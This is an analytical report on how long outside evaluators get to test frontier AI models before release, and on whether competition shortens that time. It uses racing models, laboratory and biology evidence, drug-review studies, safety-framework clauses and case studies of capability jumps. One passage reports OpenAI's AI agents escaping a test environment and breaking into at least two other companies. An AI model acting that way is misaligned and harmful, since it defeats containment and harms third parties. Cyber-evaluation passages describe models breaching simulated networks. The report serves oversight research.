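METR's time with OpenAI's models grew from six days for o1-preview to seven for GPT-4.5, at least 15 for o3 and about three weeks for GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. These published figures do not show a steady decline, whereas the press accounts describe a fall from months to weeks and then to days. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues described longer time frames as a recent improvement but noted that outside evaluators still often got days rather than weeks.

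AISI's time to test Anthropic's models went from under a week to eight days, then fell to three working days. Apollo had under a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three days with GPT-6 Astra, though these models came from different companies.

The median window in the table is about a week in both 2025 and 2026, using the shorter figure wherever two exist. The comparison is weak because it rests on nine windows from 2025 and five from 2026. METR, which tended to get more time than the others, accounts for five of the 2025 windows but only one of the 2026 windows. A change in which windows became public could therefore create or hide a trend.

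The missing figures could make typical testing time look longer or shorter than it was. A company has little reason to publicize that it gave an evaluator only three days, while an evaluator who had too little time has good reason to mention it when explaining weak results. Testing time may well have fallen since GPT-4, but nobody can measure any drop using a figure that includes recruitment.

Evaluators can also test less of what a model can do in a week than they used to, because the hardest tests now take much longer to run. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra needed 29 hours to build a working attack on a web browser, then another 12 to adapt it to the official release. An evaluator with three days could run many such attempts at once, but would have little time to study the results and try again.

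## Does competition shorten testing?

Competition probably shortens testing, but nobody has measured by how much. The most direct evidence comes from insiders, who told the Financial Times in 2025 that OpenAI was rushing its tests to keep up with rivals. By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework that could slow AI development. They say no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

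Outside experts worry about this too. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. A race in which developers or states rush out unsafe systems tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths. These ratings are opinions about harm, not measurements of how long developers test their systems.

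### Why rivals might take more risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

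A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. They all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The price is an extra risk ε of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

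(ε ÷ µ) × s × e = ε ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race between n teams that don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. Each team chooses a safety level of µ/(ne), or total safety if this comes to more than 1, where µ is how much capability matters relative to cutting precautions and e is how much a team minds a rival winning. Adding rivals doesn't change what a team gains by cutting precautions, but a team that probably won't win has less to lose from being careless. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, while five teams choose 1/5.

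If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety level, s, depends on its lead over the runner-up, ∆. The runner-up could draw level by cutting its own safety to s − ∆, which would also be the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is s × (1 − e), where e is how much less it values the leader's success than its own. The runner-up has no reason to cut its safety to catch up as long as s is at most ∆/e, so the leader chooses ∆/e, or total safety if ∆/e is above 1. A leader with a tiny lead therefore takes almost no precautions, which is worrying when some AI companies are only weeks apart.

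Armstrong and colleagues also solve the case where each team knows only its own capability. A weak team then takes more risks than a strong one because it needs the extra speed. The table applies their formulas to µ = 2, which means capability can vary twice as much as safety.

| Risk of disaster | Nobody knows any capability | Teams know only their own | Everyone knows all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
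| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak, or that the race is close, has a reason to cut precautions. But with two teams, µ = 1 and e = 0.5, information lowers the risk, from 56% if teams know only their own capability to 42% if everyone knows everything. More rivals can also lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, since only weak teams cut precautions and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

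The percentages apply only within the model, which describes a single race with one winner and one possible disaster. Real AI companies release several models a year, earn money even when they come second, and can lose customers over a bad release. The model also includes only a general level of precaution, not a testing period. It does explain how companies that all dislike disasters could still end up taking large risks.

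### How a rival changes the best launch date

A simple calculation can show what competition does to testing time. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

Suppose that releasing a model untested would cost the company an expected pL, where p is the probability of a serious accident or misuse and L is what it would cost the company. Testing finds problems, and the company fixes them, so after t weeks the expected loss is down to pL × exp(−kt). With k = 0.5, each week of testing removes about 39% of the remaining expected loss. Each week also costs the company revenue r, plus hV, the chance h that a rival overtakes it that week times the value V at stake. The total cost is

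cost = pL × exp(−kt) + (r + hV) × t

The company should keep testing until another moment of testing costs as much as it saves, which gives

t = (1/k) × ln(k × pL ÷ (r + hV))

If pL = 2,000, r = 50 and hV = 50, all in millions of dollars, the best testing time is 2 × ln(10), or 4.6 weeks. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Case | Best testing time | Expected loss left at release |
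| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4.6 weeks | 200 |
| Stronger rivals (hV = 150) | 3.2 weeks | 400 |
| No rivals (hV = 0) | 6.0 weeks | 100 |
| Tests that work twice as fast (k = 1) | 3.0 weeks | 100 |
| A less risky model (pL = 1,000) | 3.2 weeks | 200 |
| Counting harm to everyone, ten times the company's own loss (pL = 20,000) | 9.2 weeks | 200, including harm to others |

Stronger rivals, faster tests and a less risky model each cut testing from four and a half weeks to about three. But the expected loss left at release is 400 with stronger rivals, 100 with faster tests and 200 with a less risky model, so an observer cannot tell from the shorter testing time alone whether a company's releases have become more dangerous.

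This imaginary company tests too little mainly because it disregards other people's losses, and competition matters less. Removing its rivals adds only 1.4 weeks of testing, while counting the harm to everyone adds 4.6. A government that counted everyone's harm might also ignore hV, because a rival mostly gains what the company loses by being overtaken. The best time would then be 10.6 weeks, which is 6 more than the company chooses, and competition explains 1.4 of those 6. With other numbers the shares would differ, but a monopolist that bears only part of the damage still stops testing too early.

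Real testing doesn't produce evidence this steadily. An uplift study that takes four weeks may yield nothing after three, so a small cut in testing time can remove a whole kind of evidence. The company also has to guess h, and it will hurry needlessly if it overestimates its rivals. h also depends on what those rivals do. If they shorten their own testing, the company is more likely to be overtaken and has a reason to shorten its testing too.

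### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied whether people react to each other in this way. They recruited 338 people online, paired them, and had each person play a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also earned more points immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the opponent chose safe development and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent chose unsafe development.

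The race lasted nine rounds on average, and the player who had moved further won 100 points. But a player who won or tied could lose everything earned in the task. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who chose unsafe development in half the rounds under the 90% maximum had a 45% chance of ending up with nothing.

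Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, they found that players tended to copy their opponents. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds of switching to unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen unsafe.

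The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead were less likely to choose unsafe development, but only when both players had just chosen safe, and that result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe against a safe opponent, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose unsafe again.

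The experiment also cannot show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group playing without a rival. The players risked only their own winnings, whereas a badly tested AI model can harm people who had no part in the decision. Companies also have boards, lawyers and safety staff, who may react to a rival more slowly or more cautiously than a single player would.

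The copying is probably the part most relevant to AI, since companies watch each other's launches. Fernández Domingos and Han suggest that transparency and monitoring could discourage unsafe development. But their players could already see every move their opponents made, which let unsafe play spread. Safe play spread the same way, so publishing testing times might help if most companies test thoroughly but do harm if most don't.

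### Scientists who fear being beaten

The best evidence of how rivalry affects careful work outside the laboratory game comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used a public database that gives each structure objective quality scores, such as how detailed the experimental data are.

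Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential, meaning the number of citations it could be expected to attract given what scientists knew before they started. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. The high-potential structures were 4 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists finished these structures more than two months sooner, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

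Hill and Stein checked whether quality might fall because important proteins are harder to work on. They looked at publicly funded teams whose task is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These teams care less about being first, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% for other scientists. The quality of their structures fell less steeply as potential rose, as one would expect if competition were causing much of the drop.

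In another check, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with proteins from other organisms. Human proteins attract more competition because of their medical uses, but by the available measures they are no more complex. They were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and Hill and Stein estimate that this extra competition shortened the work by about two months and lowered its quality by 0.2 standard deviations. This estimate assumes that work on human proteins differs in quality only because of competition.

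The evidence on speed is firmer than the evidence on quality. In Hill and Stein's direct comparison, structures in a race took about five months less than those that weren't, but their quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein attribute the similar quality to a noisy measure of competition, since scientists hurry when they fear a rival, whether or not one exists. That is plausible, but the finding on quality then relies more on their indirect comparisons.

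They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Some imagined a project that almost certainly had no rival, and expected to spend 17 months finishing it. Others imagined a project that almost certainly had a rival, and expected to spend 11 months. But the group with a rival scored only 3.4% lower on planned checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit that they would skip checks, but if their answers are honest, people under pressure drop few checks and do them faster.

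Like these scientists, a developer testing its own model produces the work, checks it and decides when to release it. An outside evaluator is in a different position because it gains nothing when the developer launches first. AI companies also lose less by coming second than scientists do, since they can still sell their product. Competition therefore probably shortens developers' own testing too, but a figure like "a third less time" does not carry over to AI.

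The damage is also easier to repair in biology than in AI. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again, which Hill and Stein estimate has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. An AI developer cannot take back published weights or undo an attack.

### Drug reviews close to a deadline

Drug regulators are more like outside evaluators because they judge someone else's product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) works to deadlines that it agreed with the drug industry in return for fees. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and two colleagues reported that drugs approved shortly before these deadlines later had more safety problems. They had to correct their data within months, after the FDA pointed out mistakes.

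KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15% later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs. The original study found 14% and 3%. The revised percentages amount to roughly 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a few drugs can change the result considerably.

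Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli cast doubt on the finding in *Time Enough for Safety*, which reanalysed a larger follow-up that Carpenter and others published in 2012. After cleaning the data and controlling for factors the follow-up had left out, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was not neutral, since he had defended the FDA's reviews as one of its economists, but Carpenter's group also had to admit errors.

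Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided relying on the disputed deadlines by comparing approvals at different times of year. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of drug approvals came in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in Asia, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States. No official deadline explains this pattern, so Cohen and colleagues think that regulators were finishing pending work before holidays and the end of the year.

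Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths, even compared with drugs for the same kind of disease. The rushed drugs were no more novel than others, which suggests that regulators were not just leaving the hardest cases until last. The problems were worse in especially busy Decembers. Reports of side effects are a rough measure, because widely used drugs produce more of them. Cohen and colleagues could not say whether the rush did harm overall, since patients benefit from getting a good drug sooner.

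These regulators had no competitors. If the results are right, a deadline is enough to make reviewers less careful, and an AI company with no competitors could cause the same problem by setting a launch date and requiring its testers to finish before it. The drug studies are therefore evidence that short testing periods can be dangerous for AI, but not that competition shortens them.

### What companies may do when a rival is careless

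Some companies' safety policies take rivals' actions into account. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". This provision covers both of OpenAI's capability thresholds, High (the model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm) and Critical (the model creates a new kind of risk).

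OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It may then lower its safeguards only if it judges that this will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support this claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The framework's section on rival releases does apply to Critical models, but it is less permissive than Fortune made it sound. A rival's release lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards under the conditions above, but OpenAI must still, under a separate part of the framework, halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

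A sensible argument for such a clause is that one more model with a dangerous ability adds less harm if that ability is already freely available. In the timing calculation, pL is smaller, so strict safeguards and long tests gain less. But each company that uses this rule has to be only slightly more careful than the least careful developer, so one reckless release could lower the minimum standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk is the main protection against this, and OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

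OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary decisions. When its internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models. The framework does not require OpenAI to announce publicly when this affects the outcome. A rival's carelessness could therefore make a release easier without OpenAI invoking the better-known section.

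OpenAI is not alone in this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found that several measured risk relative to competitors, which they warn could weaken standards across the industry. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. This wording gives companies so much freedom that they hardly need a special clause about rivals.

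OpenAI was still using the 2025 framework well into 2026. In May, OpenAI (2026) described it as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, the company was rewriting it after the Hugging Face breach (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, used the framework to classify GPT-6 Astra as the company's first Critical model, and linked to the April 2025 announcement. The clause about rivals therefore seems to have applied when OpenAI released Astra two days later. It is unclear whether the rewritten framework keeps the clause.

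All these provisions concern safeguards, and none allows OpenAI to skip tests because a rival has done so. But OpenAI can still shorten its testing without mentioning a competitor. The framework requires automated tests of every covered model before release, while slower work, such as expert red-teaming and laboratory studies, happens when the Safety Advisory Group asks for it, and outside evaluators take part "when available and feasible".

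### Other reasons for short windows

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains faster testing by saying that advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. OpenAI therefore built automated tests that could keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check that those tests still measured the right things. If the automated tests are good, a short testing period may be as safe as a long one used to be.

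That is probably true of some tests, but automation helps less with the questions that take evaluators longest, as Apollo Research found when it tested Astra. Automation and competition are also linked, because a company that releases models more often to stay ahead of its rivals needs faster tests.

Smaller updates could also justify shorter tests. An update like GPT-5.4, which barely improved on its predecessor, gives a company less reason to repeat every slow study. That reasoning applies to routine releases, but not to Astra, which OpenAI considered more dangerous than anything it had released. If companies matched testing time to risk, Apollo should have had an unusually long time to test it.

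Another possibility is that evaluators are scarce and short of money. This would explain why companies use few outside evaluators and why those evaluators run fewer tests than they would like, but not why a company with a willing evaluator gives it the model only days before launch.

Lawrence Chan's explanation, that evaluators cannot insist on more time, fits the Astra case better. Constantin reported on 18 August that Astra was close to the Critical threshold, and OpenAI released it to selected organisations on 3 September. The company therefore knew for at least 16 days before the release that the model might be unusually dangerous, while Apollo's testing took three days. Unless Apollo needed a version that was not ready until late, OpenAI could have given it more time without delaying the launch.

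METR's history with OpenAI also fits poorly with the idea that competition steadily shortens testing. The time METR had to test OpenAI's models grew between o1-preview and GPT-5, while DeepSeek and Google were catching up with OpenAI. METR might have had even more time without that pressure, but other factors clearly affected it too.

A better test would compare pre-release windows when a rival was close behind with those when the developer had a comfortable lead. Hill and Stein could make such comparisons because they had more than 16,000 structures. For AI there are about twenty published windows, from evaluators doing different work, and companies rarely reveal whether they moved a launch date because of a competitor. With so little data, even a large effect of competition could go unnoticed.

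### The race to the top

Competition can also reward caution. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that a careful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are possible and making rivals want to copy them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives hiring as an example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

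Amodei gives no figures and has an obvious interest in the argument, but the mechanism is believable because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers. Amodei accepts that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and describes the race to the top as a way to counteract it. This strategy gives a company a reason to stay in the lead, where it has more influence over its rivals, but Amodei acknowledges that doing so speeds up the whole field.

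Competition for staff or customers may have encouraged AI developers to use embedded evaluators. Amodei says that Anthropic committed to them voluntarily and on its own, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. But the White House was urging companies to take similar steps in the meantime, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from competition.

Testing time is a harder case because recruits and customers can't reward a company for a six-week testing window they never hear about.

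Liability could have a stronger effect. In the timing calculation, a company that had to pay for all the harm it caused would test for 9.2 weeks instead of 4.6, even with rivals just as close behind. Current penalties are far lower. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, and it is unclear what counts as a violation. The hypothetical company in the calculation loses that much revenue in less than four hours of delay. Even unlimited liability would not fully work for the worst disasters, because a company cannot pay more than it is worth.

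Companies sometimes accept delays despite competition. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale, and OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1. OpenAI also paused training after its own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies, as Axios reported in July. OpenAI has since described a pause in training and evaluation as a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary. In each of these cases, the company already knew of a specific danger. A delay is harder to justify while tests are still running and may find nothing.

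## When did capabilities jump, and what did the assessments of the time catch?

In the best-known cases, the developer noticed a jump before release, sometimes during training. Outsiders usually learned how large it was weeks or months later, and few forecasters had expected it. Whether a result counts as a jump can also depend on which earlier trend an analyst compares it with and how the test is scored.

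### Measuring a jump

The size of a jump, in months, is a model's distance above the trend line divided by the trend's monthly progress. On an index that rises 15 points a year, or 1.25 a month, a model 5 points above the line is 4 months ahead.

Measuring a jump in months allows comparisons between tests with different scales, but the result depends on the slope of the trend line. On an index that rises 6 points a year, the same 5 points equal ten months. The result also depends on which models the analyst fits the line to. Including models from after the jump pulls the line upwards and hides part of the jump.

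Another limitation of Epoch AI's general index is that a statistical model sets its scale, so ten points near the bottom may not be the same gain in ability as ten points near the top.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues reported that some abilities seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, the small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on three-digit addition, while the largest ones did far better.

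Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that much of the suddenness came from how the tests were scored. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting the whole answer right is p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting one digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
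| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a test accepts only perfect ten-digit answers, raising a model's accuracy per digit from 50% to 70% barely changes its score, but raising it from 70% to 90% lifts the score from 3% to 35%. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for its arithmetic, the improvement was smooth. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities showed up under two all-or-nothing metrics. Small test sets can also hide early progress, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will usually score zero on 100 questions.

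An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one for judging danger. An exploit that almost works is of little use to an attacker, so the sudden rise from 3% to 35% may be what matters in practice. But partial credit can give evaluators an earlier warning, since it shows progress while the rate of complete success is still close to zero. Choosing the right partial measure before the jump is difficult because nobody knows yet which steps will be hard.

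### GPT-4

GPT-4's jump is hard to express in months of progress because Epoch AI regards GPT-4 as the first true frontier model in its index, which leaves no earlier frontier trend for comparison. GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 113. At the later rate of about 6 points a year, that 13-point gap equals more than two years of progress.

That estimate is rough. The 90% interval for GPT-4's score runs from 121 to 130, and the June version of GPT-4 scored four points lower than the March one. Still, no model in the index beat the March version for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which scored only 0.3 points higher.

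OpenAI had predicted part of the jump. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), it accurately forecast GPT-4's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power. It also forecast how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve. OpenAI acknowledged that other abilities were harder to predict. On one reasoning test, for example, larger models had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

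GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 had scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 seven months before releasing it, so the company and its red-teamers knew about the new abilities long before the public did. No government institute was regularly testing frontier models at the time, so there was no earlier official assessment that GPT-4's results could contradict.

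### The first reasoning models

OpenAI's reasoning models can be compared with an earlier trend. Epoch AI fitted one line to the record-setting models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, and another to the record-setting reasoning models. The first rises by about 0.53 points a month and the second by about 1.18. The table compares each model with the first line, extended by seven weeks for o3.

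| Model | Release | Score | Score on the earlier trend | Jump |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 8 months |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 16 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.4 | 20 months |

Even if the trend line is exactly right, the uncertainty in o1's score means the jump could have been anywhere from 12 to 18 months. The reasoning models had started a faster trend, and o3 was only about one month ahead of it.

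The jump would have been hard to see in September 2024. Epoch AI's 90% range for the score of the next record-setting model without reasoning was about 127 to 138, and o1-mini was within that range even though it was a reasoning model. Only the full o1, three months later, was clearly outside it.

OpenAI published its system card for GPT-4o in August 2024, five weeks before the first o1 models came out. It knew the new models reasoned better and said so at launch. METR, which had six days with o1-preview, got a less clear result. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), neither o1-preview nor o1-mini outperformed Claude 3.5 Sonnet on METR's agent tasks with a simple harness, but with a harness adapted to the model, o1-preview outperformed the other public models METR had tested. On Epoch AI's index, o1-preview scored almost six points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so a hurried evaluator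 with the wrong harness could have missed about eleven months of progress.

The public had more warning about o3, because OpenAI announced it 117 days before release. But nobody could yet tell whether o1 and o3 were a one-time jump or the start of faster progress. Epoch AI later estimated that growth in its index had sped up by 90%, using data through at least November 2025, fourteen months after the first o1 models. It dated the speed-up to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released any reasoning model, which shows how imprecisely such a method dates a change. It also estimated that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40%, starting in October 2024.

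In a further analysis, Epoch AI found a speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems that allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their reinforcement learning on such restricted tasks.

The speed-up was also uneven between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's analysis, broke the index down by company and found that the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. An evaluator who watched only the industry's best score could therefore have missed a jump at a company that was catching up.

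### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview 19 days later. Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's previous frontier model and the most capable model in its latest report on catastrophic risk.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers Opus 4.6 itself a notable jump in cyber ability (*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*). Mythos Preview came soon after that jump but still surprised many people outside Anthropic.

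Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval, three to thirteen months). GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later, was about three months ahead (interval, one to five months).

These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can exploit a known flaw by turning it into a working attack. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. At 21 organisations that Epoch AI tracked, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had also provided up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so older models might have found many of the same ones with the same funding. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor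 flaw and reported four that were not real.

Early test results led some people to conclude that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI says this happened because some testers had used an early checkpoint, which was about as good as GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the version Anthropic released in April, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older benchmarks. An outside evaluator who had only the early checkpoint and those benchmarks would have missed most of the jump.

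Anthropic found in its own assessments before release that Mythos Preview was a larger jump than most previous releases, with gains above the earlier trend. It still concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The cybersecurity results led Anthropic to restrict access to the model.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found continued improvement on short tasks and a much larger gain on multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended company network. In 3 of 10 attempts, it also completed a second simulation that no other model had finished. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended network. Epoch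 AI's estimate of seven months came in June, 65 days after the restricted release.

Whether Mythos Preview broke the trend in general ability is disputed. Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Mythos #3* that it did not, after allowing for the time since Anthropic's last model and the company's renewed ability to build bigger ones. Mowshowitz considers the bigger size the real break. Claude Fable 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored only half a point above the trend on Epoch AI's general index in June, which put it about two weeks ahead. The same score in April would have put Mythos Preview two and a half months ahead, well short of seven months.

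METR later estimated that capabilities inside Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research work. nostalgebraist suspects the cause was instead the same gain from reasoning training that OpenAI had seen a year earlier. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well.

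The data are not yet enough to distinguish these explanations. METR warned that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. The difference matters to evaluators because a single jump uses up a safety buffer once, while a steeper slope makes every later assessment go out of date sooner.

### GPT-6 Astra and the UK's hardest network

After Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones, the UK institute built harder simulated networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. It has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted weaknesses (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

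OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every attempt. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra, from September, broke in on all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no one was actively defending the network. A set-up error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended.

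A change from no successes to all successes can't be converted into months of progress, because GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed narrowly or badly. Long chains of steps also make the change look more abrupt, for the same reason as with the ten-digit sums. A hypothetical attack with 40 steps would succeed 1.5% of the time if each step worked 90% of the time, and 67% of the time if each step worked 99% of the time. A model that can retry failed steps does better, but the pattern is similar. On the institute's earlier networks, researchers could also compare the average number of steps each model completed.

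Scoring alone probably doesn't explain the whole change. The two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen in its networks before. They also kept improving after reaching a perfect score, and time and cost can reveal such progress. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

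OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical before releasing it in September, so its own tests had caught the danger. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, finishing four days before the launch. It published the results on 1 December, two weeks after the launch.

The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that it had expected the network to hold "for a lot longer". The institute had spent five months on a harder test because it expected models to improve, but it underestimated how fast they would. The public did not learn whether a model could break into a better-defended network, a question the institute had left open in April, until almost eight months after Mythos Preview's release.

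### ARC-AGI-3

Progress on ARC-AGI-3 looks even more sudden. The test is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%, according to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3*. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

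The formula for converting score gains into months of progress does not work here. It divides a gain by the trend's monthly increase, which is almost zero while every model scores close to zero, so any later gain can look like centuries of progress. The designers also chose puzzles that the models of the time could not solve, which guaranteed low starting scores. Such a test can show how quickly a specific weakness disappears, but it shows little about how much general ability has improved.

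Almost 30 points of the final score depended on the set-up. The higher score is a fair measure of what the model can do with help, because adapting a harness is a normal part of elicitation and a determined user could do the same. The score on the standard set-up is better for comparing companies. Mowshowitz reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

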